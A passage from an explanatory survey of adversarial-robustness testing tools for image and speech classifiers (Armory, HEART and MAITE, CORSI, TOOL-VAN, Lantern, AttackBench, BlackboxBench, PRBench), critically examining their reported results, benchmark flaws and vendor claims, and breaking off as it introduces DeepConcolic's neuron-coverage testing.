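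### One Armory scenario, from configuration to result

Armory came out of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a DARPA programme that paid researchers to develop defences against adversarial attacks and needed a way to judge them. According to DARPA (2021), developers often believe that a defence works against a whole range of attacks, then find that it fails against minor variations. In response, Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built a set of public tools, with Armory at the centre. Google Research contributed "test dummies", which are defences already known to be broken. Testers practise on these, and if they find a dummy robust, they have made a mistake in the test.

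Armory takes its attacks from ART and adds scenarios, each of which specifies the data, a baseline model, the attacker's aims and abilities, and the metrics. Armory's *Scenarios* lists scenarios for photographs, satellite images, video, speech and poisoned training data, but none for reinforcement-learning policies.

One scenario tests a detector on street scenes viewed from overhead, rendered in the driving simulator CARLA. Each image contains a green area where the attacker may place a patch. The data set records the lighting, so Armory can draw the patch as if someone had printed it and laid it in the scene. The attacker may change the colours inside the green area by any amount but may not change anything outside it, so the size of the area limits the attack, as ε does in an ordinary PGD test.

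The tester runs a configuration file with one command, `armory run`. Armory then downloads the data, the model weights and a container, which is a sealed package of software with fixed library versions. Containers help make the run repeatable and keep frameworks separate. Armory's *Getting Started* advises against installing two frameworks together because their dependencies may conflict.

Inside the container, Armory runs the detector on the clean images, generates the patches, runs the detector again and writes the scores to a results file. One block of the configuration file selects the metrics and, according to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, whether to record averages, a score for every image, or both. If an attack aims for a particular wrong answer, Armory records each score twice, once against the true labels and once against the attacker's target.

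Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports results for 20 overhead images. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects, labels them correctly and gives the correct boxes the highest confidence. The defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in the image and may remove some of the attack.

| Detector's input | Attack | JPEG defence | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | False detections per attacked image |
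|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Robust DPatch | No | 0.65 | 0.43 | 16.9 |
| Colour | Robust DPatch | Yes | 0.59 | 0.40 | 9.0 |
| Colour | Adversarial Patch | No | 0.65 | 0.05 | 56.1 |
| Colour and depth | Robust DPatch | No | 0.66 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| Colour and depth | Robust DPatch | Yes | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | No | 0.66 | 0.14 | 29.5 |
| Colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | Yes | 0.70 | 0.16 | 25.7 |

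Adversarial Patch does far more damage than Robust DPatch on the same images, probably because the step in which Armory draws the patch is differentiable for Adversarial Patch but not for Robust DPatch. Adversarial Patch can therefore follow the gradient from the detector's loss back through the lighting and perspective to the printed colours.

The table has no row for Adversarial Patch against the colour detector with JPEG compression. Armory's developers say they couldn't produce that result because their JPEG code isn't fully differentiable. So the attack that reduced the undefended detector's score to almost nothing was never tested against the defence. Someone who saw only the colour detector's defended score of 0.40 would have no reason to suspect it could do worse. The developers could run the combination on the detector that also uses depth, and there JPEG compression raised the score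 under attack by only 0.02, which may be noise on 20 images.

The depth results also assume that the attacker can alter the measured distance to the patch by up to three metres, which seems generous for a printed sheet. When the developers cut that allowance to three centimetres on a separate set of 15 images, Adversarial Patch still lowered mAP from 0.58 to 0.19. The images and other settings also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the attack doesn't need much control over depth.

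Armory also has a speech scenario, and one of its baseline models is Deep Speech 2, a recurrent recogniser. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* measures the power of the speech relative to the perturbation in decibels, so the perturbation has 1% of the speech's power at 20 dB and 0.01% at 40 dB. Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 10% on clean recordings. Untargeted PGD raised this to 46% at 20 dB and 33% at 40 dB. The defence, MP3 compression, increased the error rates further, to 53% and 36%.

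Word error rate can be low even when a transcript reverses the speaker's meaning. If a recogniser transcribes "he is a good person" as "he is a bad person", only one word in five is wrong. Armory's developers therefore ran a second attack, designed to make the transcript contradict the speaker. At 40 dB, it succeeded on 53% of recordings without MP3 compression and 34% with it, so compression helped against this attack even though it had made results worse against the first.

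In the speech results, the error rate for the "imperceptible" attack described earlier falls from 63% to 20% and then 11% as the attack runs for more iterations. The developers were almost certainly counting errors against the sentence the attacker wanted, in which case 11% is close to complete success. They didn't label the figures that way, so a reader who interprets them like the other figures would conclude that the attack gets weaker the longer it runs.

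Configuration files can also become hard to follow. Armory's documentation calls the format for poisoning tests "complex and disorganized" and warns that Armory ignores any metrics added to the metrics section of those files.

### Whether Armory is still maintained

According to Two Six Labs' *armory-testbed*, the original version of Armory is only for researchers in the GARD programme, and everyone else should use its successor, armory-library. GARD has since ended, and according to the successor's README (Two Six Labs' *armory-library*), the original will not be developed further.

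The successor is an ordinary Python library that needs no container, but it covers much less. According to Two Six Labs' *Getting Started*, it supports image classification and object detection. It specialises in evasion attacks, with poisoning planned for later. The speech and video scenarios and the recurrent network, Deep Speech 2, remain only in the old version. Even there, the developers had marked Deep Speech 2 for removal and added HuBERT, a transformer for which they had published no results.

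The successor's condition is also doubtful. Its tutorial has unfinished sentences, such as "we need a adapter because ????". As of October 2025, the latest release listed in TwoSix's *armory-library* (2023) was from June 2024. The repository record for Two Six Labs' *armory-library* (2023) shows that the developers were still changing the code in July 2025, so anyone who installs the released package misses a year of changes.

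### HEART and the MAITE protocols

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs, partly funded armory-library. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says JATIC is meant to solve the problem of defence programmes each writing their own test tools, with little guarantee that the tools are mature or will work together. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) adds that the Pentagon's testers lack experience with AI and that there aren't enough tools for realistic operating conditions.

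IBM's HEART keeps a selected part of ART. It sorts attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, what kind of perturbation they make, and whether they need white-box access. It also attaches metadata to assessments and has a web front end for users who prefer to write little code. Its *heart-library* divides the code into attacks, metrics, and estimators that wrap the model under test.

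HEART is a shorter version of ART that also follows MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a set of protocols that JATIC tools share. A Python protocol lists the methods an object must have, but doesn't require the object to inherit from a particular class. A supplier can therefore meet the requirements by giving a model the right methods, without rebuilding it around MAITE.

In the MAITE (2025) documentation, each unit of data consists of an input, a target and metadata. For an aerial detector, the input is an image and the target is a set of boxes with labels and scores. The metadata might record the drone's altitude. MAITE defines each component by what it takes and returns.

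| Component | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The position of one item | That item's input, target and metadata |
| Data loader | A request for the next batch | A batch of inputs, targets and metadata |
| Augmentation | A batch of data | The same batch, modified |
| Model | A batch of inputs | A batch of targets |
| Metric | Predicted targets and true targets | A score |

An augmentation is anything that alters the data before the model receives it, such as a blur or an attack. It receives the targets along with the images because some changes affect both. If a perturbation shifts an image ten pixels to the left, the true boxes must shift with it, or the metric will penalise correct detections.

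MAITE's model protocol has no method for gradients, so a model that implements only the protocol is a black box, and a tester can't run PGD on it through the protocol alone. HEART's estimators provide gradients by wrapping the network itself, much as ART's do. White-box tests therefore still require access to the network and framework-specific code, even with the common format.

MAITE also leaves open some details that affect test results. The developers of XAITK, a JATIC tool that highlights the parts of an image behind a model's decision, found that the classifier protocol accepts either logits or probabilities. XAITK works on probabilities, so they had to work out which kind each model returned and convert the logits. The same ambiguity can undermine a robustness test, because an attack that treats probabilities as logits can stall. Two models that comply with MAITE can therefore need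 different settings for an attack to test them fairly. MAITE also has no standard for building test pipelines or keeping records of them, although its developers would like the protocols to make one possible. Armory's configuration files and containers did more to make a run repeatable.

Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) uses the augmentation slot for accidental disturbances, simulating changes that come from the sensor and its surroundings. Kitware describes these perturbations as validated for specific sensors. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* lists adapters that turn them into MAITE augmentations. A tester can therefore keep the model, images and metric fixed, swap an NRTK blur for a HEART attack, and measure mAP under each. The tester still can't tell from the two scores whether the detector handles blur better than attacks, because there is no common scale for a three-pixel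 blur and an attack budget of 8/255.

These tools are all for images. CDAO's slides limit JATIC to testing models, not whole systems, and put image classification and object detection first. NRTK has adapters for both tasks. JATIC's *MAITE* describes protocols for supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples. An LSTM that classifies a whole recording could in principle fit these protocols, with the recording as the input, but neither HEART nor NRTK documents tools for sequences. Reinforcement-learning policies don't fit at all, because the protocols assume a data set that exists before the test begins.

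HEART's *DoD Tutorial* shows how a convenient tool can produce a misleading number. In it, a fictional Pentagon engineer tests a drone's object detector. She loads five aerial photographs, calculates mAP to confirm that the detector works, and gets a perfect 1. But almost any detector would score 1 on this test, because the "ground truth" is the detector's own output, minus the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 or less. The boxes she removed don't lower the score, because mAP ranks boxes by confidence and these rank below all the matches.

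Comparing a detector's output under attack with its own clean output is a reasonable way to measure how much the attack changes the output, and it also confirms that the software runs. However, it doesn't show whether the detector can find vehicles. The tutorial opens with the danger of a detector mistaking a tank for a civilian car, but the detector it uses has no label for tanks.

### What CORSI and TOOL-VAN claim

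Armory and HEART are open source, so anyone can read which attacks they run. Two suites from smaller companies are harder to assess.

In *CORSI*, Vasan and Chelian describe a suite from their company, Quantum Ventura, that evaluates models in white-box mode, where the source code and the model are available, and in black-box mode, where the structure of the application is unknown. They claim that CORSI produces a report on areas of risk, rates the model for safety and robustness, and defends it against adversarial attacks. They name Lockheed Martin as a development partner.

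The CORSI abstract doesn't identify any attack, library or verifier that CORSI uses. It describes the networks CORSI covers only as "a variety of Machine Learning networks", so it's unclear whether CORSI can test a recurrent network or a reinforcement-learning policy. The abstract also doesn't include test results or a sample rating, or explain how CORSI calculates its ratings.

The strongest claim is that CORSI's tools "ensure unacceptable behaviors will not occur". Only a formal verifier could ensure this, and only for a precisely stated property and set of inputs. A verifier needs the network's weights, so the claim can't be literally true of a large network in black-box mode. In white-box mode, it depends on which verifier CORSI uses and what that verifier proved.

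Charles River Analytics is developing *TOOL-VAN* (Toolbox for Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Components) for the US Navy under a contract with the Office of Naval Research. The company says that users work by drag and drop, and that the software chooses a suitable verification method from its toolkit, then produces a report with predictions of how the model will behave across a range of conditions. It also says that the first phase showed such a tool was feasible, and that the second is to add more formal verification methods and improve the interface.

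The company claims that TOOL-VAN can expand one test image into a set of variations in contrast, lighting or weather, and evaluate the model over all of them. The two-input model from the beginning shows why this can work. If a change in lighting raises both inputs by b, the score at (1, 0.8) becomes 2(1 + b) − 3(0.8 + b) + 1 = 0.6 − b, so the decision stays the same for every b below 0.6. When each input could change independently, the limit was 0.12. A verifier can often cover a much wider range when only one quantity varies.

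However, the resulting proof applies only to the formula. Rain is harder to express as a formula than a uniform change in brightness, so a model verified "in the rain" has been verified only against someone's approximation of how rain changes the pixels. Charles River doesn't explain how it represents weather.

It also doesn't name the algorithms in the toolkit, the kinds of network it accepts or any test results. The nearest public clue is a Navy call for proposals from January 2023, which HigherGov's *Verification of Intelligent Autonomous Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence Components* reproduces. The Navy wanted a user-friendly toolbox of verification methods and gave Marabou, ERAN, Neurify and Verisig as recent examples. The call fits TOOL-VAN closely but doesn't mention the product or the company, so it isn't evidence that TOOL-VAN contains any of these tools.

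The same call covers verification of complete control systems as well as single networks. One of its examples is an unmanned aircraft that refuels in flight by steering a probe into a hose trailing behind a tanker, so each error in its vision affects the next camera image. Charles River's examples of changing light and weather concern a network's response to an image, and the company's description does not make clear how far TOOL-VAN can track the effects of errors from one image to the next.

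Choosing the verifier automatically probably helps people who have never used one, since, according to the Navy's call, users may have to tailor proofs by hand for each application. But the choice affects the result, because an incomplete verifier leaves some cases "unknown". A report that counts these cases as warnings makes a safe model look risky, and one that omits them can make a risky model look safe. Readers therefore need to know which verifier ran and how many cases it left undecided.

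### Lantern, a workbench for one attack at a time

In *Lantern*, Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory take a different approach to helping non-experts. They argue that attacking thousands of images with the same settings poorly imitates a real attacker. Someone who wants to defeat a face-recognition system needs to alter only one photograph of one face, and can keep adjusting the attack until it works and the changes are hard to see.

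Lantern puts a web interface on top of ART. The user uploads an image, picks a model and an attack, and can draw a mask over the part of the image that the attack may change. Lantern then displays the original image, the altered image and the difference between them. It creates the input fields for each attack from the parameters and default values in the attack's code, so developers don't have to design a form for each new attack.

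This saves work, but it also gives ART's defaults, including the PGD budget of 0.3, to beginners, who are least able to question them. When Young and colleagues used PGD on a face-recognition model, they found that budgets above 0.1 left the image visibly noisy and suspicious. An experienced tester would lower the default before running anything. A beginner using Lantern can at least see the noisy image and work out that something is wrong, which a table of success rates wouldn't show.

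The article has two worked examples and no success rates. In one, the user restricts the attack to a minivan's bumper and tries to make the model classify the minivan as a sports car. The authors report success but write that the model classified the altered image as a minivan, presumably a slip. They mention that Lantern could later be connected to Armory to give users more quantitative results. For now, Lantern can show that a particular image is vulnerable but isn't built to estimate how often a model fails.

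### Gains and losses of integration

The main benefit of integration is comparable results. Because Armory held the images, attacks and metric fixed, its developers could show that adding depth information raised mAP under the Adversarial Patch attack from 0.05 to 0.14. Two teams using their own scripts would have had trouble agreeing on that result. Integrated tools also help testers avoid the mistakes with pixel ranges and logits described earlier, provided the integration sets these correctly.

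But if the scenario is fixed, a supplier who knows that the buyer will run PGD and two patch attacks can tune a defence against those attacks. The defence may then fail against a small variation, as DARPA observed. Testers can reduce this risk by altering Armory's scenarios. Selecting fewer attacks makes the problem worse, although HEART's users can go beyond its selection because ART is installed with it, and the tutorial imports PGD directly from ART.

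Armory, HEART and Lantern all run ART's code, so a mistake in one of ART's attacks can produce the same wrong result in all three. Repeating a HEART test in Armory is therefore not an independent check. The dependency list for armory-library, as indexed in 2024, requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART. This makes old results easier to reproduce, but it also keeps out all later corrections, and 1.15.1 is among the versions affected by the critical flaw in loading model files.

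A buyer who receives only a single rating also can't tell which attacks it covers. In Armory's overhead scenario, the colour detector keeps 66% of its clean mAP under Robust DPatch and 8% under Adversarial Patch, and a rating that averages the two would be 37%. All three figures are correct for the same detector on the same 20 images, and a supplier who gets to choose will quote the 66%.

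## AttackBench: measuring whether the attacks in a library work

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is poor, and robust accuracy is the same either way. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the attacks themselves, by running many of them on the same models and comparing the results.

### Gradient masking

An attack can miss a nearby adversarial example because of gradient masking, as it did on the earlier model whose score was multiplied by 1,000. Rounding the inputs also masks gradients. Suppose the two-input model rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before it calculates the score. At x = (1, 0.8), moving either input by 0.01 changes nothing after rounding, so both slopes are exactly 0 and PGD does not move. But (0.84, 0.96) rounds to (0.8, 1.0), where the score is 1.6 − 3 + 1 = −0.4, so the model assigns it to class B. The model is therefore not robust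 at ε = 0.16, but PGD fails to find this adversarial example.

Random starting points hardly help. The slopes are 0 almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it starts, and only about 3% of the allowed square gives class B. A score-based attack that tries steps of 0.01 also finds a flat score. With steps of 0.1, it measures slopes of 2 and −3, the same as before the rounding, so it can attack normally.

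Masking can also come from training rather than from an added processing step. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 image network with CVaR, a method that makes 20 copies of each training image with random noise and concentrates on those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network kept 33% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 0% under a 20-step Carlini and Wagner attack, both with white-box access. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses the difference between raw class scores instead of the usual classification loss, so the training probably masked the usual loss.

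### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A tester could have caught that error by running several different attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four that needs no tuning. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls.
- A targeted version of APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and follows a different loss.
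- FAB looks for the nearest failure by treating the model as linear around the current point.
- The Square Attack, which uses only scores, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The loss in targeted APGD is a variant of the difference of logits ratio:

L = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, L is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If a designer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, L is still −0.5, so the attack keeps its gradient.

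The Square Attack covers cases where no loss has a useful gradient. It changes inputs by the full ε, so on the rounded model it would soon try the corner (0.84, 0.96) and succeed. AutoAttack reduced the CVaR network's accuracy to 0%, as the Carlini and Wagner attack had.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to a fixed size, such as 8/255 in the maximum norm for CIFAR-10. It excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero and models that randomly change their inputs, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. Researchers still use both AutoAttack and RobustBench. Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack in November 2025 for their main comparison of worst-case robustness, and at least five of the nine models tested in AttackBench came from RobustBench.

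RobustBench compares models under one set of attacks. It can't show how good those attacks are, or whether another library's version of them works equally well.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, kept the models fixed and compared the attacks. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and, where available, from the code of each attack's inventors. Besides ART, the libraries were:

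- Foolbox, which Brendel, Bethge and others wrote for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX;
- CleverHans, an early library by Papernot, Goodfellow and others;
- Torchattacks and DeepRobust, both for PyTorch;
- AdvLib, by Rony and Ben Ayed, who are also among AttackBench's developers.

Five of the nine models classify CIFAR-10 images: one undefended network, one with a certified defence, one with a defence that obscures gradients, and two trained on adversarial examples. The other four classify ImageNet images, and three of them were also trained on adversarial examples.

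Every attack got the same budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes (gradient computations) per image, which allows 1,000 steps of plain PGD. Counting steps alone would be unfair, because some implementations compute two gradients per step and others restart several times. AttackBench wraps the model and counts the passes. After the 2,000th, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, since some libraries return only the last one.

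Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, while others, such as PGD, need a fixed perturbation budget ε. To compare them, AttackBench runs the fixed-budget attacks at ten values of ε per image. It starts at 1/255 in the maximum norm, doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range. Each value of ε gets only about 200 passes.

For each attack, this gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. The lower the curve, the better the attack. AttackBench then builds a reference curve from the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. The optimality score is

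optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest successful perturbations are 1, 2 and 6, in units of 1/255. Then ε₀ = 6 and A* = (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3. The attack under test needs perturbations of 2 and 4 for the first two images and fails on the third, so A = (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4. Its optimality is (6 − 4)/(6 − 3), or 67%.

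The example also shows two weaknesses of the formula. Missing the third image did not lower the attack's score, because the best known perturbation for that image already equals ε₀. Easy images therefore count for more than hard ones. If the third image had needed a perturbation of 60 instead of 6, the same attack would have scored (60 − 22)/(60 − 21), or 97%. One very hard image can give every attack on that model a high score, so an optimality of 90% may mean different things on different models.

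The reference is also only the best result from the attacks tried, so if they all miss a nearby failure, none of them scores lower for it.

### The same attack in different libraries

The clearest gap is between the original code for APGD and ART's version under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all pixel values. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 models, the original reached an optimality of 90.9% and ART's version 25.6%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes through the model before ART's version has tried the smaller perturbation budgets.

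This is a difference in settings rather than a bug. A user can set the number of starts to one, and ART's version would probably do much better with more passes. But a tester who compares two models by testing each with a different library, at default settings and the same computing budget, could easily mistake this difference for a difference in the models' robustness.

The gap also depends on the model under attack. These are the maximum-norm optimality scores for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, as percentages.

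| Attack and source | Undefended | Obscured gradients | Adversarial training with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| APGD, AdvLib | 97.9 | 95.8 | 98.7 |
| APGD, ART | 93.2 | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4 | 76.0 | 94.6 |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 88.6 | 80.9 | 97.8 |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 86.0 | 81.7 | 97.9 |
| PGD, ART | 77.4 | 86.6 | 96.8 |
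| FAB, AdvLib | 97.7 | 0.6 | 98.4 |

ART's APGD is weak against defended networks, which are the ones a tester most needs to measure correctly. A test on an undefended network would reveal little of this weakness.

Cinà and colleagues conclude that the best implementations mostly come from AdvLib, Foolbox and the attacks' original implementations, and that those in ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust do less well. The PGD results are less clear-cut, since ART's version is the weakest of the five on the undefended network but the strongest on the network with obscured gradients. CleverHans has no PGD result in this norm, but its Carlini and Wagner attack did about as well as AdvLib's and Foolbox's on the undefended network in straight-line distance. With one-step FGSM, all five libraries tested scored 56.2% on the undefended network, probably because a single step leaves few settings that can differ.

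An attack's original code is not always the safest choice. On ImageNet in the maximum norm, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97.0%, while the original scored 39.1%. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio loss by default, whereas the original runs used the usual classification loss.

FAB's score of 0.6% looks like an effect of gradient masking. With no limit on the perturbation, FAB fooled that network on 99.9% of images, but nearly always with far larger changes than other attacks needed. FAB and DeepFool both estimate the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the model's score by the size of its gradient. In the two-input model, this gives the correct straight-line distance, 0.6/3.61 = 0.166. If a defence made the gradient ten times smaller without moving the boundary, the estimate would be 1.66 and the attack would move much too far. PGD in the maximum norm uses only the signs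 of the gradient, so its size doesn't matter. DeepFool also scored about 1% on this network, while nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale their gradients in some way.

### Faults in the code and in the benchmark

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors but describe only three. The original code of one attack, a later relative of the Boundary Attack, crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified at the start. DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on certain label values, and a version of Foolbox's FMN attack that limits the number of changed values crashes when it projects a point back into the allowed set. ART's five random starts do more harm than these crashes because the attack finishes normally and returns a plausible number, so the tester may not notice the problem.

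AttackBench's result for the Torchattacks version of APGD should have looked suspicious. On the undefended network, the attack made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rate of 5.2% is about the share of images that the network misclassifies anyway. The attack evidently never ran, so by the formula its optimality should be close to 0, but AttackBench's tables give 66%. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time, the Torchattacks version did about as well as the original, with an optimality of 98.5%. They explain neither result. Anyone who uses the rankings should therefore check the success rate and the number of passes as well as the optimality.

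The developers also have a stake in the results, since some of them created AdvLib and the attacks σ-zero and DDN, which rank first in two of the four norms. However, the code is public, and other researchers developed APGD, which leads in the maximum norm.

In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that a certificate of robustness may be invalid if the attack behind it was weak. They mention the European AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. They also maintain an online leaderboard where developers can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. A tester can use it to choose an attack, but should still check the defaults, because AttackBench ran nearly everything at default settings and the libraries have changed since 2024.

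### BlackboxBench: what black-box access costs

AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for black-box attacks. Its current version has 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that transfer examples from a substitute model. The main tests use 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 0.03 of the pixel range, slightly under 8/255.

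Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. This is five times the number of passes in AttackBench. They allowed 100,000 for targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong class, because most of the attacks would not have produced a single adversarial example with 10,000. At ten milliseconds a query, 10,000 queries take 100 seconds and 100,000 take almost 17 minutes, so a targeted test that used the full limit on each of 1,000 images would run for more than eleven days.

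Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 1/255, the best score-based attack fooled ResNet-50 on 31% of images. At 32/255, every score-based attack reached 100% except NES, an early method that estimates gradients from random samples, which reached 79%. On some images, all the query-based attacks failed or needed very many queries. Zheng and colleagues found that these images lie far from the decision boundary.

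BlackboxBench averages query counts only over successful attempts, so a poor attack can look efficient unless the average is read alongside the success rate. For example, an attack that breaks ten easy images in 200 queries each and fails on the other 990 has an average of 200.

The best score-based attacks take an initial direction from a substitute model and correct it using queries. One of them, MCG, had the best results overall. How much work black-box testing takes therefore depends partly on whether the tester already has a model similar to the target.

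Defended models are harder to attack. In targeted tests, score-based attacks needed between a few thousand and 40,000 queries per image, far more than the 1,000 that NIST gives as typical for recent black-box attacks. Two of the attacks that use only the model's final decisions often failed on every image, while two others, SFA and RayS, succeeded on more than 70%. The same model could therefore look completely robust or mostly vulnerable, depending on which attack the tester chose.

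AAA, a defence in BlackboxBench, alters the model's output scores to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues call it an ideal lightweight defence because it sharply reduces the success rate of those attacks. But it works only against attacks that use scores. It is much like gradient masking, with misleading scores instead of misleading gradients, so a tester should repeat the test with a decision-based attack before trusting the result.

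Among the attacks that only transfer examples, the best combination fooled the 17 target models on an average of 78.5% of images. It pairs SIA, which applies many transformations to each image, with a method that attacks five substitute networks together. Those five networks are also among the targets. If the attack fools its own substitutes nearly every time, the average for the other twelve is about 70%.

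Several transfer attacks that build up momentum from past gradients worked best with exactly 10 iterations and became less effective with more. A tester who ran 50 iterations to be thorough would be using a weaker attack and would get a higher robustness figure.

### Probabilistic robustness

All these benchmarks ask whether any allowed perturbation fools the model. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that do not. For an input x with correct label y, Zhang and colleagues define it as

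PR(x, γ) = P( F(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is random noise from a stated distribution, limited to a radius γ. PRBench estimates this probability by drawing 100 noisy copies of each image. It covers 229 trained models, seven data sets and ten network designs, and compares methods of training for robustness.

The two measures can disagree almost completely. These results are percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The last two columns cover only the images the network classifies correctly without noise.

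| Training | Accuracy, no disturbance | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, noise up to 8/255 | PR, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| With PGD examples | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

AutoAttack makes the ordinary network misclassify every image, but random noise of the same maximum size changes only 2.4% of the network's correct decisions. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, as the earlier linear example showed.

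Zhang and colleagues argue that the probability is more relevant for a product that faces accidents rather than attackers, because many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level. It is also much easier to measure, because the tester needs only black-box access and 100 queries per image, gradient masking can't affect the result, and standard statistics give the margin of error. An attack result has no margin of error, because nobody knows how much a better attack would lower the result.

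The argument against it is that attackers don't choose perturbations at random. A model with a PR of 99.9% can still fail every time against someone who knows which perturbations make up the remaining 0.1%. A small failure rate can also produce many errors. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and every frame carries noise of this kind, a failure rate of 2.4% means about 40 wrong decisions a minute.

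With noise up to 0.12, the ordinary network's PR also falls from 47% for uniform noise to about 30% for Gaussian or Laplace noise. All three change each pixel independently, unlike fog or motion blur, so these figures are a poor guide to performance in bad weather. To measure worst-case accuracy, the tester must choose a norm and a budget, but not a distribution.

PRBench also reports the share of images with a PR of at least 99%, which allows one failure in the 100 draws. An image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of passing.

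Zhang and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples usually improves both measures, and usually improves PR more than methods designed to improve it. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. But their PR figures exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training produces many more of those. Multiplying PR by ordinary accuracy gives a rough share of all images that the network classifies correctly under noise. At 8/255, this share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the one trained on PGD examples. At 0.12, the shares are 45% and 80%. For a product exposed only to slight noise and no attackers, the ordinary network is the better choice, even though AutoAttack fools it on every image.

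## DeepConcolic and testRNN: generating tests from a network's internal activity

Robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness both depend on how often a model gets disturbed inputs wrong, but neither measures how much of the network those inputs exercised. Ten thousand noisy copies of one photograph may activate much the same neurons, and the tester would learn little about the rest of the network. Software engineers measure how much of an ordinary program its tests exercise, and call this coverage. DeepConcolic and testRNN apply the idea to image networks and LSTMs, and generate new tests to increase coverage.

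### From code coverage to neuron coverage

For ordinary software, the simplest measure of test coverage is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Tests can't reveal a bug in a statement they never run. Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because processing a single image runs nearly every line of the code. The network's learned behavior depends on its weights, and different images use those weights differently.

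*DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage. Most image networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron with a positive sum is active, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC = (neurons activated by at least one test) / (all neurons).

Even a large test set can leave many neurons inactive. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

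Some researchers count a neuron as active only if its output, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer, exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested one digit network on the same images at two thresholds and found 95% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

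Avionics standards require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is stricter than statement coverage. Suppose an aircraft sounds a warning if it is flying low and its landing gear is up. Testers have to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. That takes three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where the aircraft is low with its gear down, and one where it is high with its gear up.

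In the version for networks, called sign-sign coverage, the decision is whether a neuron is active, and the conditions are whether the neurons in the previous layer are active. Each target is a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. To cover a pair, the tester needs two inputs that differ in whether the earlier neuron is active and whether the later neuron is active, but not in which other neurons in the earlier layer are active. Two layers of 100 neurons each have 200 neuron-coverage targets and 10,000 sign-sign targets.

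A third criterion, neuron boundary coverage, asks for inputs that push each neuron above or below set bounds, usually the range seen in training.

### One step of DeepConcolic

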